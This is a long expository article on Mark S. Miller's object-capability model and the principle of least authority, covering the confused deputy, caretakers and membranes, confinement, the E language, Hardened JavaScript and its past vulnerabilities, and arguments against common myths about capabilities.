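# Mark S. Miller's object-capability model and the principle of least authority

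## Why programs hold more authority than their tasks need

In the object-capability model, one part of a software system can affect another only if it holds a reference to it. A reference is a pointer that no program can forge, and it both identifies a thing and gives its holder access to it. The computer scientist Mark S. Miller set out the model in his doctoral thesis at Johns Hopkins University, in a form general enough to cover both programming languages and operating systems. The model's purpose is to put into practice the principle of least authority (POLA), under which each program gets only the authority it needs to do its job. A program's authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it.

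Most software violates the principle of least authority. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire needs some processor time and memory, a window to draw in, the player's clicks and keystrokes in that window, and one file for saving scores. On the widely used operating systems of 2006 (Miller lists Windows, the Unix variants, Macintosh and PalmOS), it ran with every right of the player's account. It could delete any file the player could delete, search the player's email for something to sell, or install a back door and send spam. Solitaire itself probably does none of this, but an attacker who exploits a bug in the game gains all of those rights. If the game had access only to its window and score file, the attacker could do no more than spoil the game or falsify the score.

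Users had little choice but to give a card game more authority than it needed. They could run it as an ordinary application, with all their rights, or as an applet, a small program that runs in isolation with almost no rights and could not even save a score to a file the player chose. Sandboxes sat in between. Someone writes a fixed list of rights into a policy file, and the program gets those rights at launch. Whoever writes the list has to guess, because the player picks the score file during the game. The list must either leave that file out, so that saving fails, or cover every file the player might pick. Some sandboxes add rights while the program runs, but in *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) thought this no better, since the user then faces "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". They held that nobody can tell how much authority is adequate until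 someone makes a request.

POLA resembles an older and better-known principle, "least privilege". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles and says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the ways in which privileged programs can interact, so there are fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Miller doesn't dispute this, but he uses a different name because he finds it unclear what they meant by a privilege. It could be a right that a program holds directly or anything the program can bring about, and the two differ greatly.

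### Two ways to copy a file

How much authority does a task need? Miller's answer starts from two Unix commands that do the same thing. Each copies the contents of `foo.txt` into `bar.txt`:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes `cp` two file names as strings. `cp` then asks the operating system to open the files with those names. Because nobody knows beforehand which files the user will name, `cp` must already be able to look up names among the user's files and have the right to read and write any file the user might name. The least authority with which `cp` can do its job is therefore the user's entire authority over the file system.

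In the second, the shell itself looks up the names. It opens `foo.txt` for reading and `bar.txt` for writing, then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are handles to the open files. `cat` copies from one to the other without receiving either file's name. It needs only the right to read the first file and write to the second.

Unix runs both `cp` and `cat` with all of the user's rights, so in practice `cat` is no safer than `cp`. But someone could cut back `cat`'s rights further without breaking it. An administrator who confined `cp` to a single folder would break it the next time a user wanted to copy something elsewhere, whereas a confined `cat` would still work because the user's command line passes it the rights it needs.

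How much standing access a program needs depends on how requests designate the things they are about. If a request gives a file name that the program has to look up, the program needs standing access to everything that could be named. It needs no standing access if the request carries the open file instead. Few people would think of this design choice as a security decision, but it determines the minimum authority that any policy must leave the program. Miller finds it ironic that systems of the time supported both styles, but their designers described only the name-based one as access control. He also thinks that a shell built for least authority differs from an ordinary one mainly in omitting the name-based style, which `cp` uses.

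### The confused deputy

Excess authority is one problem with passing names. Another can arise even when a program holds only the rights it needs. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could give the name of a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's group had also set the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, and to write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. Users were not supposed to write in SYSX, so the group gave the compiler a special right, the "home files license", to write files in its own directory. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user learned that name and supplied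 it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested permission to open (SYSX)BILL for writing, the operating system granted it because of the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. Hardy goes through the obvious repairs:

- The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory. But users have good reasons to send output to other directories.
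- It could refuse files in SYSX. But the programmers wrote the output code before that directory name existed, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might legitimately want output there.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL. But that was not the only sensitive file in SYSX, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the group granted the license, and noticing this would have required examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had one authority from the user who ran it and another from the license, but no way to specify which one it was using when it asked to open a file. This is why a program tricked into using one party's authority for another party's purpose is called a confused deputy.

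Tymshare first tried to fix the problem with a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. A compiler using the user's authority would have correctly failed to open (SYSX)BILL. But some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protecting. The rules for opening a file had also been growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them out, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

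His solution was to pass the file in place of its name. In the vocabulary of the object-capability model, the compiler receives capabilities, meaning references to something other than plain data. Rerun the story that way:

1. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability to the statistics file. It gets no license over the directory.
2. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to the file that is to receive it. To pass one, the user must already have one.
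3. The compiler writes statistics through the first capability and debugging output through the second. It looks up no names, and the operating system never has to decide whose right applies.
4. The user who has learned the name (SYSX)BILL has no capability to that file, so there is nothing to pass. The attack stops before the compiler is involved.

An administrator with access to the billing file can still send output there, which the checks on names would have prevented. The compiler also needs no revision when new files appear in SYSX.

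Deputies can still make mistakes. A badly written compiler could mix up its two capabilities and write debugging output into the statistics. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) grants that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. It makes the narrower claim, which seems right, that an attacker cannot harm a file merely by naming it if designation and authority are inseparable.

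The same paper introduces the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, which is what went wrong at Tymshare. When a Unix program calls `open()` with a file name, it presents no credential, and the system decides whether to allow the call by checking the rights of the account the program runs under. The Tymshare compiler worked like this, and so does `cp`. Such programs cannot tie each right to the purpose it was granted for, because they never handle the rights one at a time. Switching hats let the compiler choose only between two large bundles of rights, and it still received the file name separately from any right to use the file.

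### Permission and authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" loosely to mean a subject's ability to access a resource. Miller's thesis distinguishes authority from permission, which is a direct right to use an object. Authority covers all the effects a program can cause, including those it causes through others.

Miller gives an example with two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix file `/etc/passwd`, which lists a system's user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob lacks that permission but has permission to send messages to Alice, which writes whatever text Bob requests into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to `/etc/passwd`, even though the file's permissions do not include Bob. This authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behavior. If Alice's code were changed to ignore Bob, Bob would lose the authority while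 every permission stayed the same.

The distinction also helps define a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems, defines one with four conditions. Let *U* be a user, *D* a deputy, and (*o*, *r*) a privilege consisting of an object *o* and a right *r* over it. Confusion occurs when *U* lacks (*o*, *r*), *D* has it, *U* sends *D* a request, and *D* exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence. The overwritten billing file meets these conditions, but so does the statistics file. The user had no right to write to (SYSX)STAT, the compiler did, and running the compiler caused it to write there, as Hardy's group intended. The four conditions describe authority without permission, which is Bob's situation and also that of anyone who uses a service that keeps its own records. The definition also needs to require that the deputy used the right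 for a purpose other than the one it held the right for.

Checking current permissions is trivial, but it is an unsafe way to determine whether Bob can ever affect a file, because it misses what he can do through Alice. Computing his eventual authority exactly is intractable, since it depends on how every program along the way will behave. One can instead assume the worst of every program and check whether any chain of permissions leads from Bob to the file. This catches every dangerous arrangement but also flags many harmless ones. For instance, even if Alice accepted from Bob only changes to his own entry, the analysis would treat him as able to change the whole file. Miller prefers to take account of the known behavior of some programs, such as Alice, while assuming the worst of the rest.

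POLA and least privilege can also differ here. If a privilege is a permission, then Bob, who is only permitted to talk to Alice, satisfies least privilege even though he can rewrite the account file through her. Saltzer and Schroeder don't make clear whether they intend this narrow reading. Their glossary defines "permission" but not "privilege". Their technical discussion concentrates on direct access, which favors the narrow reading, but they call this perhaps the chief defect of their approach and see no conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently. Miller avoids the ambiguity by using the word "authority", which includes indirect access.

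### Where the ideas came from

Miller traces the model to a paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, which he dates to 1965, on an operating-system design in which programs reach things through capabilities. In 1973 Carl Hewitt and colleagues, inspired by the early programming language Smalltalk, proposed Actors, a model of computation in which objects interact by sending messages. Miller says his own rules for how objects acquire references essentially restate Hewitt's. Hardy and the company Key Logic built KeyKOS, an operating system based on capabilities, and Hardy reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. The company Electric Communities created the first version of E, a secure programming language that Miller helped to develop, and used it to build a shared virtual world. When the company's business plans changed, its board released E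 as open source. In 2003, *Capability Myths Demolished* replied to researchers who held that capabilities could not do certain basic jobs. Miller's 2006 thesis covered the model, E and a desktop system built with E. Designers of AI agents, programs that use tools and services on a person's behalf, now draw on these ideas too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) derives its treatment of delegated authority from object-capability theory and credits Miller with developing that theory.

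## Building a system in which access travels only by reference

Hardy's compiler is safe with its two capabilities only if it has no other way to reach a file. Isolating every object in a system this way takes five steps, and a mistake in the first makes the other four ineffective.

An object in the model is either a primitive or an instance, which combines code with state in the form of a table of references. An instance does nothing until it receives a message, which can carry references as arguments. While responding, the instance can use only the references in the message, those in its own state, and any constants in its code. Miller's model has three kinds of primitive. Data, such as the number 7, never changes. Devices connect the system to the outside world, so a program can use the network only if it can reach a network device through its references. Loaders turn code into running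 instances. The model does not try to keep a program from obtaining data it can guess, "whether 7 or your private key".

### Step 1: close every other path

In object-oriented languages, objects already interact mainly by sending messages on references. Turning such a language into an object-capability language is mostly a matter of removing four things:

- **Forged pointers.** C++ lets a program convert an integer into a pointer, so code can reach an object by guessing its address.
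- **Access to private state.** If Bob can read Alice's variables, Bob gets every reference in them.
- **Mutable global state.** Two objects that can both write to a global variable can pass references through it, even if nobody introduced them to each other.
- **Built-in names that carry authority.**

The last of these concerns the loader, which takes the code and a table that supplies a reference for each name the code uses but doesn't define. If the new instance gets references only from this table, whoever calls the loader can withhold any permission by leaving out the corresponding reference. Miller calls this property loader isolation. He uses the term "magic name" for a name that brings in authority from outside the table. Unix has many of these, because a program can make system calls that reach well beyond what its parent process passed to it. E's loader also recognizes a few names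 from outside the table, such as `true` and `throw`, but they carry no authority.

Java has unforgeable pointers and private fields, yet it fails this test. Its static variables belong to a class rather than to any single object, so any code that can name the class can use them to leave references for other code. Miller thinks this alone would not disqualify Java, since one can treat the class as an object with its own state. He rules Java out because of how it loads classes. A Java program that loads untrusted code can write a `ClassLoader`, which decides what class each name refers to. But the `ClassLoader` cannot override certain system class names, and some of those classes provide authority that the loading program cannot withhold. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, tries to remove all authority that code can reach through class names. Miller doesn't blame Java's designers, who were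 not aiming for object-capability security and came close to it anyway.

Mistakes at this step are hard to notice. A leftover global variable doesn't make any program malfunction, so ordinary testing will not find it.

### Step 2: grant access by passing references

Once the other paths are closed, Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways. (Miller gives his objects human names, and all three here are objects.)

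1. **Initial conditions.** Bob already holds the reference when the system starts.
2. **Parenthood.** Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to the new object.
3. **Endowment.** Alice holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob, and puts that reference in Bob's initial state.
4. **Introduction.** All three already exist. Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message with Carol as an argument: `bob.foo(carol)`.

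It follows that two unconnected groups of objects can never become connected. Suppose no object in either group holds a reference into the other. Creating an object can't connect them, because the creator gets a reference to the new object, which places it in the creator's group, and can endow it only with references from that group. Sending a message can't connect them either, because a message travels along an existing reference, so the sender and receiver are already in the same group, and the sender can include only references it holds. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If a few objects do hold references into both groups, only those objects can connect the groups further, so a reviewer can concentrate on their code.

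The proof depends on the rule that an introducer must already be able to reach both parties. Miller notes that Cal-TSS, an early capability system, let a program give a capability to a recipient it could not itself reach. The proof also covers only paths inside the system, so two groups that each have a network device could still exchange data through the outside world.

The usual mistake at this step is to grant too much, because a reference permanently lets its holder call all of an object's public methods. Miller's example is an object that stores a bank balance and has methods for both reading and setting it. A spreadsheet that only needs to display the balance could also set a false one if given a reference to this object. He splits the object into two that share a hidden variable. The account manager keeps the one that sets the balance and gives the spreadsheet the one that reads it.

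### Step 3: narrow and withdraw access

A reference has no expiry date, and the model has no operation for taking one back. Alice can get the same effect by giving Bob a caretaker, an object that forwards messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Miller credits this pattern to Redell, who published it in 1974. Suppose that Carol is an address book. In JavaScript, a caretaker for it could look like this:

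```js
function makeCaretaker(book) {
  let target = book;
  function live() {
    if (target === null) throw new Error("switched off");
    return target;
  }
  const caretaker = {
    lookup(name) { return live().lookup(name); },
    add(name, phone) { return live().add(name, phone); },
  };
  function switchOff() { target = null; }
  return [caretaker, switchOff];
}
```

A call before and after the switch runs as follows:

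1. Alice calls `makeCaretaker(carol)`, passes the caretaker to Bob and keeps `switchOff`.
2. Bob calls `caretaker.lookup("Dan")`. The variable `target` still refers to Carol, so the caretaker calls `carol.lookup("Dan")` and returns Dan's phone number.
3. Alice calls `switchOff()`, which sets `target` to `null`.
4. Bob makes the same call again and gets an error.

Bob still has permission to call the caretaker, but calling it no longer gives Bob any authority over the address book. Bob still has Dan's number, because no pattern can withdraw information that a program has already read.

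Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives a version that also discards its target permanently, while the one in Miller's thesis can be switched on again. Both forward any message, so a single definition works for every kind of object.

This caretaker fails if `add` returns the address book itself, a common convention that lets programmers chain calls. When Bob calls `caretaker.add("Eve", "555-0100")`, he receives a direct reference to Carol, and `switchOff` no longer cuts off his access. Miller and Shapiro warn that the simple caretaker is safe only if Alice can assume that Carol never gives clients direct access in this way.

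When Alice can't assume this, a membrane solves the problem. It lets data through unchanged but wraps every capability that passes in either direction in a new caretaker, and one switch controls all the caretakers. When `add` returns Carol, Bob receives a wrapped Carol. If Bob passes Carol a callback function, Carol receives a wrapped callback, and the membrane wraps any capability Carol sends through it. Bob and Carol stay separated even if both try to connect, provided they had no other connection to begin with. Miller's short version has the right security properties, but he says it is not yet efficient enough for practical use.

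Caretakers and membranes are ordinary programs, which limits the harm from bugs in them. A faulty access rule in an operating system exposes all of the system's users, whereas only Alice relies on her caretaker.

### Step 4: run code from someone you don't trust

A caretaker limits what Alice gives to Bob, but it can't remove references Bob already had. To know everything a program can reach, one has to control what it receives when it is created.

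Miller compares this to buying a pocket calculator in the days before wireless. A customer, Cassie, might not trust the manufacturer, Max, to get the sums right. She could still enter her financial data safely, because she could see that no wires led out of the box. In software, references take the place of wires, and confinement means running Max's code so that it can reach only what Cassie gives it:

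1. Max passes the text of his program to a function called `makeFactory`, which both he and Cassie rely on. It returns a factory that contains the code and no references to anything outside.
2. `makeFactory` also puts a mark on the factory that no other code can apply. Max sends the factory to Cassie, whose program rejects any object without the mark.
3. Cassie asks the factory for a calculator and supplies a table of references, perhaps just a display. The factory passes Max's code and Cassie's table to the loader.

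The new calculator can reach only what Cassie put in the table. If she makes two calculators, they can't communicate unless she connects them. Max gets some protection too, since the factory will run his code for Cassie but not show it to her. The factories in KeyKOS were more flexible because Max could include references of his own, though Cassie's check would pass only if she approved of them.

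Confinement fails if Max offers Cassie a calculator that is already running, because she cannot tell what else it is connected to. It also fails if the loader recognizes magic names that carry authority. Even without these failures, Miller's claim covers only communication through the system's official operations. A program might still leak information by varying how long its calculations take, and he leaves such hidden channels out of the model.

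### Step 5: cross between machines

E groups objects into vats. A vat is roughly a process, with its own memory, a single thread and a queue of incoming messages. Objects in the same vat can call one another directly, as in `bob.foo(carol)`, and the caller waits for the result. Between vats, E allows only the eventual send, written `bob <- foo(carol)`, which adds the message to the queue of Bob's vat while the sender carries on without waiting. Each vat takes one message at a time and finishes all the work it causes before starting the next. Nothing else can change the vat's objects in the meantime, so E needs no locks and conventional deadlocks cannot occur.

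Eventual sends are useful even on one machine. Miller describes a bank account that reports its balance to a finance program and then to a spreadsheet:

- A $100 withdrawal brings the balance down to $3,900, and the account calls the finance program directly.
- The finance program responds to any balance below $4,000 by depositing $1,000. This starts a second round of reports inside the first, and the spreadsheet shows $4,900.
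- The first round then resumes and tells the spreadsheet that the balance is $3,900, which is now wrong.

With eventual sends, the account queues both of the first reports before the finance program can react, so the spreadsheet gets $3,900 first and $4,900 second.

An eventual send immediately returns a promise, which is a reference to a result that does not exist yet. Programs can send messages to a promise before the result arrives. For example, `(bob <- x()) <- z(dave <- y())` sends three messages at once instead of waiting for a reply between them, which saves a lot of time over long distances. If a call fails or the connection drops, the promise breaks, and so do any promises that depend on it. Promises can also get stuck waiting for each other in a circle. Miller knew of only two such bugs in years of work by perhaps 60 programmers, though he concedes others may have gone undetected.

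Miller treats access control and concurrency control as one problem because both limit the effects objects can have on each other. Access control deals with who can affect what, and concurrency control with when. He argues for combining them by pointing to cases that neither can handle alone. Suppose Alice tells the address book, on another machine, to delete Dan's entry, and then passes Bob a reference to the address book. Many systems deliver messages in order only if they travel on the same reference. Bob's query travels on a different one, so it could arrive before the deletion and return an entry that Alice thought was gone. E prevents this by giving Bob a reference whose messages arrive only after those Alice had already sent. The next stronger rule in the standard classification, causal order, would also delay messages Bob sends on any reference to the address book he already held.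 Miller did not know how to enforce causal order on a machine that might misbehave.

E uses cryptography to protect references between machines. A remote reference consists of a fingerprint of the host vat's public key, hints for finding that vat on the network, and a long random number that identifies the object. When Alice passes Carol to Bob, Alice's vat sends all of this to Bob's vat. Bob's vat finds Carol's vat, checks its key against the fingerprint, and makes it prove it has the matching private key. Bob's vat reveals the random number only after these checks. This stops other vats from impersonating Carol's, and Bob can't contact an object whose number he has never received.

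Cryptography by itself cannot enforce everything that a single trusted platform can:

- **Confinement.** Cassie can't check what a remote machine is connected to or how it runs code. She and Max need a machine that they both trust, and if there isn't one, she can't use his calculator on these terms.
- **Channels for data only.** A remote reference is just a string of bits. If two machines can exchange data, they can also exchange access.
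- **Reliable revocation.** If the caretaker runs on Alice's machine, all of Bob's messages must pass through it. If it runs on Carol's machine, a network failure could block Alice's message to switch it off. Miller's remedy is a caretaker that switches itself off after losing contact with Alice for a set time, though Bob keeps access until then.

### The same steps in JavaScript

Miller later helped bring the model to JavaScript through Caja, a compiler that Google developed for third-party web code. Web applications generally removed scripts from content that other people supplied. In *Caja*, Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) proposed a way to run those scripts safely instead.

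Other changes went into the language itself. Agoric (2018), the company whose founding team included Miller, says that the team, and Miller in particular, championed several additions on JavaScript's standards committee, including `Object.freeze`, proxies and promises. With proxies, a caretaker can forward any message without listing every method, just as caretakers in E can.

Hardened JavaScript goes further by adding three features. *SES*, the documentation for the software that implements them, describes how they work:

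- `lockdown` freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so that one program can't alter them to interfere with another.
- `harden` freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties. The caretaker above needs this, because in ordinary JavaScript Bob could replace its `lookup` method and deceive anyone else who used it.
- `Compartment` runs code with its own set of global names and, by default, no access to the network. Its creator chooses what else to supply, much as Cassie fills in the table for Max's calculator.

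Compartments lack a working clock and random-number generator by default, because programs could use them as hidden channels. Compartments do not limit how long code runs or how much memory it uses.

Endo, a framework built on Hardened JavaScript, adds eventual sends and references between machines. It also works with LavaMoat, a tool that drafts policies for people to review, each listing the capabilities that one third-party library appears to need. Agoric uses Hardened JavaScript to isolate smart contracts, and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses it to isolate plugins and reduce the risk from compromised libraries.

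In 2026 SES is still a shim, add-on code that supplies a proposed feature to existing JavaScript engines. According to an undated forum post, *What is the current status of SES, tinySES and Jessie?*, the proposal's supporters planned to seek approval for a reduced version of `Compartment` first, then for `lockdown` and `harden`. Miller has also taken smaller pieces to the committee. According to HardenedJS's *SES 1.9.0 introduces immutable ArrayBuffers*, the committee agreed to study his proposal for blocks of bytes that no program can change.

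Isolation has failed several times. In 2017 browsers added new ways to run code from text, which Caja did not recognize and could not block. *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14* (Reid, 2017) called the result "a complete breach of the Caja sandbox". Google archived Caja in January 2021, saying that Caja had not kept up with security research. Programs that still depended on it remained exposed. NVD's *CVE-2021-32798 Detail* describes how an attacker could bypass an outdated copy in Jupyter Notebook, a popular programming tool, and run code on a victim's computer.

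SES has had serious flaws too. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) describes a flaw that could let confined code leak information or run arbitrary code, depending on the host program. OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025) covers a flaw that made some of a web page's variables visible to code in compartments, in effect giving that code magic names. The developers have fixed both flaws.

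The 2017 and 2025 failures both belong to step 1, because confined code could reach something that nobody had passed to it. That step is never finished in JavaScript, since any new language feature can open another path. Audits can also miss existing paths. Three engineers spent four weeks examining SES in June 2021 and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities. If OSV is right to list every version before the 2025 fix as affected, that flaw was already present during the audit.

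## Telling object capabilities from access lists and keys

The word "capability" is a poor guide to how a system works, because designers have applied it to very different mechanisms. In POSIX 1003.1e, a specification for Unix-like systems, "capabilities" are a fixed set of flags. One of them, `CAP_CHOWN`, lets a program change the ownership of any file on the system, whereas an object capability can refer to a single file. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, describes four models of access control and seven properties that distinguish them, which an engineer can use to test a system. The names of the properties use "authority" for roughly what Miller's thesis later calls "permission".

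### Four models and seven properties

In all four models, subjects hold permissions to use resources. A subject might be a user account, a running program or a single object, depending on the system.

- **Access lists as columns.** Each resource has an access control list (ACL) that says which subjects may use it and how.
- **Capabilities as rows.** Each subject has a list of the resources it may use. It doesn't have to pick an entry from the list when it makes a request.
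- **Capabilities as keys.** Each subject holds keys that nobody can forge, but it can copy them for anyone it likes. To get in, it must choose both a door and a key.
- **Object capabilities.** A permission is a reference to an object, every subject is also a resource, and references travel only in messages sent along other references.

| Property | Question | Access lists | Rows | Keys | Objects |
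| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. No designation without authority | Does naming a resource always convey permission to use it? | never | open | no | yes |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | Can subjects create new subjects? | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Does each subject manage the permissions it holds? | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
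| D. No ambient authority | Must a subject select the permission it is using? | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Composability of authorities | Are resources also subjects? | open | open | no | yes |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | Must X have access to Y before passing Y a permission? | open | open | no | yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | Can programs create new resources? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

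"Open" means that the model leaves the question unsettled.

Least privilege needs properties B and G: a program can't have its own small set of permissions unless it counts as a separate subject, and nobody can restrict access to one new file unless the scheme can single it out. `CAP_CHOWN` fails on G. If a system has B, it still needs E to withdraw access that one program has given another, and F to confine that access. Without D, a deputy can't keep one party's permissions apart from another's. A implies D because, under A, every request that names a resource also carries the chosen permission.

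Even A and D don't rule out every confused deputy. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), using a deputy that copies whatever an attacker writes in one place into a protected place. The attacker never supplies a reference to the protected place, so controlling references doesn't prevent the attack. They compare this to an attack that inserts harmful text into a database through a web server.

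Applied to real systems, the test gives these results:

- **Unix files** fail A to F. The read, write and execute settings for a file's owner, its group and everyone else are what Heiser (2025), in *Object Capabilities*, calls a compressed ACL. Any program can name a file it has no right to open, and all the programs one user runs count as a single subject.
- **Unix file descriptors**, the handles that `cat` works with, come close to passing all seven. A descriptor can refer to a pipe that leads to another program, so E holds for whatever a pipe can do (jumping to the middle of a file isn't possible). F is doubtful. Programs send each other descriptors through sockets, and an ACL controls access to those.
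- **SPKI certificates** are signed statements that grant access to a resource. They have B, C, D and G. They lack A, because a certificate contains the resource's name in readable form and anyone can use the name separately. They lack F, because a holder can send a copy to anybody. E is possible in principle, but Miller and colleagues had not heard of anyone doing it.
- **E** has all seven.

The conclusion about file descriptors applies only to the descriptors themselves, because the rest of Unix still has ambient authority. Capsicum, a later addition to Unix, limits what a program can do with each descriptor and has a mode that stops the program from creating new ones to get around those limits, as a reader explained in a comment on LWN, a Linux news site.

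Retesting systems that others have already classified can reveal mistakes. The 2003 paper lists Cal-TSS as having all seven properties, but Cal-TSS lacks property F because it let programs give capabilities to recipients they couldn't reach.

### The equivalence myth

In 1971 Butler Lampson described permissions as a table, now called the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. Suppose Bob and Carol may read the file `/etc/motd` and Alice may not. An ACL system records this by column, attaching a list to the file that includes Bob and Carol. A capability system records it by row, with an entry for the file in Bob's list and another in Carol's. Since both hold the same information, many people concluded that the two designs are equivalent. Miller and colleagues, with his permission, name the security researcher David Wagner as someone who believed roughly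 this until one of them convinced him otherwise.

The argument works for any single moment, but the matrix doesn't show who may change its cells. Lampson suggested rules for this, although most people remember and teach only the matrix. In the ACL systems Miller and colleagues knew of, whoever can change one entry in a resource's list can generally change them all. In capability systems, subjects pass on permissions they hold themselves. An ACL system and a capability system can therefore start with identical matrices and permit quite different changes.

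The matrix also doesn't show which way the references point. An ACL is stored with the resource and refers to subjects. A subject must designate the resource some other way, such as by a file name, and this name can't convey permission because the permission is stored with the resource, so no ACL system can have property A. A capability refers from the subject to the resource, so it can both designate the resource and convey permission to use it.

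The direction of the references also affects how finely a system can divide its subjects. Someone has to keep the subject names on each ACL up to date, which is hard if programs come and go every second, so designers use subjects that seldom change, mainly user accounts. This difficulty is only practical. Lampson suggested that single processes could be subjects, and his ACLs would have identified them by special keys instead of names. An ACL system could therefore conceivably let programs create new subjects as they run. Engineering cannot remove the other difference, which is that an ACL system lets a program name a resource without having authority to use it.

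Rajani and colleagues isolated that difference in a formal proof. In their small programming language, each memory location *r* has an owner *O(r)*, and code running with rank *ρ* may write to *r* only if *ρ* ≥ *O(r)*. They gave the language two sets of rules:

- Under access control, the system checks the rank when code tries to write to a location.
- Under capabilities, it checks earlier, whenever a calculation produces a reference for writing. Code never gets hold of such a reference unless it may use it.

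A formal proof shows that access control permits every step that capabilities permit, and some that they forbid. Suppose that some code may write to *r1* but not to *r2*, and tries to store a reference to *r2* in *r1*. Access control allows this because the code is writing only to *r1*. Capabilities forbid it because the code may not hold a reference to *r2*. Both designs prevent code from writing directly to a location without the right to do so, but they differ in what programs may name and pass around. The proof's capability rules consult a written policy at every step, which makes them closer to the membranes in the Firefox browser than to E.

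*ACLs don't* argues that access lists can't make correct decisions about interactions among more than two parties, because messages lose the necessary information as they pass between programs. It attributes cross-site request forgery to this loss. In that attack, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send requests that another site accepts as the visitor's own.

### The irrevocability myth

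In 2001 Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell wrote that when capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Their claim has some basis, because even an object's creator can't take back a reference to it that another object holds.

Alice can revoke access with a caretaker, which leaves Bob with his reference but makes it useless. If Bob passes it to Ted, Ted also gets only the caretaker, so Alice can cut off both of them with one switch. Property E makes this possible, since a caretaker is a resource to Bob and a subject to Carol. A key, by contrast, can't contain a program that decides whether to open the door. Miller and colleagues point out that the CAP-III system put Redell's 1974 design into practice. Long chains of caretakers could be slow, but a system can record where each chain leads, as KeyKOS and EROS (another capability operating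 system) did.

Researchers went on calling revocation impossible even though, as far as Miller and Shapiro knew, none of them had pointed to a flaw in Redell's reasoning. These critics were counting permissions. Bob never had permission to use Carol and never lost his permission to use the caretaker, so by that count Alice has revoked nothing. But she has changed what Bob can bring about, because he can no longer act on Carol through the caretaker.

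The myth still contains a practical warning, which is that Alice has to plan ahead. If she gives Bob a direct reference and regrets it a month later, she has no switch, whereas the owner of a file with an ACL can strike Bob off at any time. Other designs also require some preparation:

- *Capstone* (2023) proposes processor hardware with special revocation capabilities. They don't permit access to memory, but their holder can cancel every capability that overlaps with them. A program has to create one before it divides up its memory for others.
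- *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (2012) describes capabilities that are signed certificates. A service can cancel the outstanding ones by raising a version number on the object. This cancels everyone's at once, unless the service keeps a separate number for each group of users. It can use a proxy instead, but then has to do work similar to maintaining an ACL.

### The confinement myth

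Paul Karger wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems had "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Much of the support for this view came from a three-page paper that W. E. Boebert published in 1984. It concerned a system that stops secrets from moving to lower levels of secrecy by letting a subject read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. The rule about writing is called the star property.

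Miller and colleagues reconstruct Boebert's attack with two subjects and two segments of memory. Alice and the segment Low are at the lower level, and Bob and the segment High are at the upper one. An all-knowing authority hands out only the capabilities that the rules allow. Alice can read and write Low and can write to High. Bob can read and write High and can read Low. Then:

1. Alice takes her capability for writing to Low and writes it into Low.
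2. Bob reads Low, as he may, and finds the capability there. He can now write to Low, which the rules forbid.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and writes it into Low, where Alice can read it.

The authority made no mistake, and neither Alice nor Bob broke into anything. Boebert concluded that no unmodified capability machine can enforce the star property. By "unmodified" he meant a machine in which capabilities alone control programs' access to storage.

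The attack needs Low to pass capabilities as well as data from Alice to Bob. KeyKOS, EROS and E prevent this by treating moving a capability as a different operation from moving data. A file descriptor, for example, is just a small number to a program, such as 3. If Alice writes "3" into a file and Bob reads it, he gets only a number, which in his program refers to whatever is third on his own list. The authority can therefore issue separate capabilities for reading data and for reading capabilities, and likewise for writing, and it lets only data cross between the levels. Alice can still leave her capability in Low, but Bob can read only the data there, so his attack fails at step 2.

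This machine still satisfies Boebert's definition of "unmodified", because capabilities still control all access. But he also described a capability as a reference plus a mode such as read or write, and the reply depends on having more modes than his example had. A defender of Boebert could fairly call that a modification, but nobody invented it to answer him, since nearly all capability systems already made the distinction.

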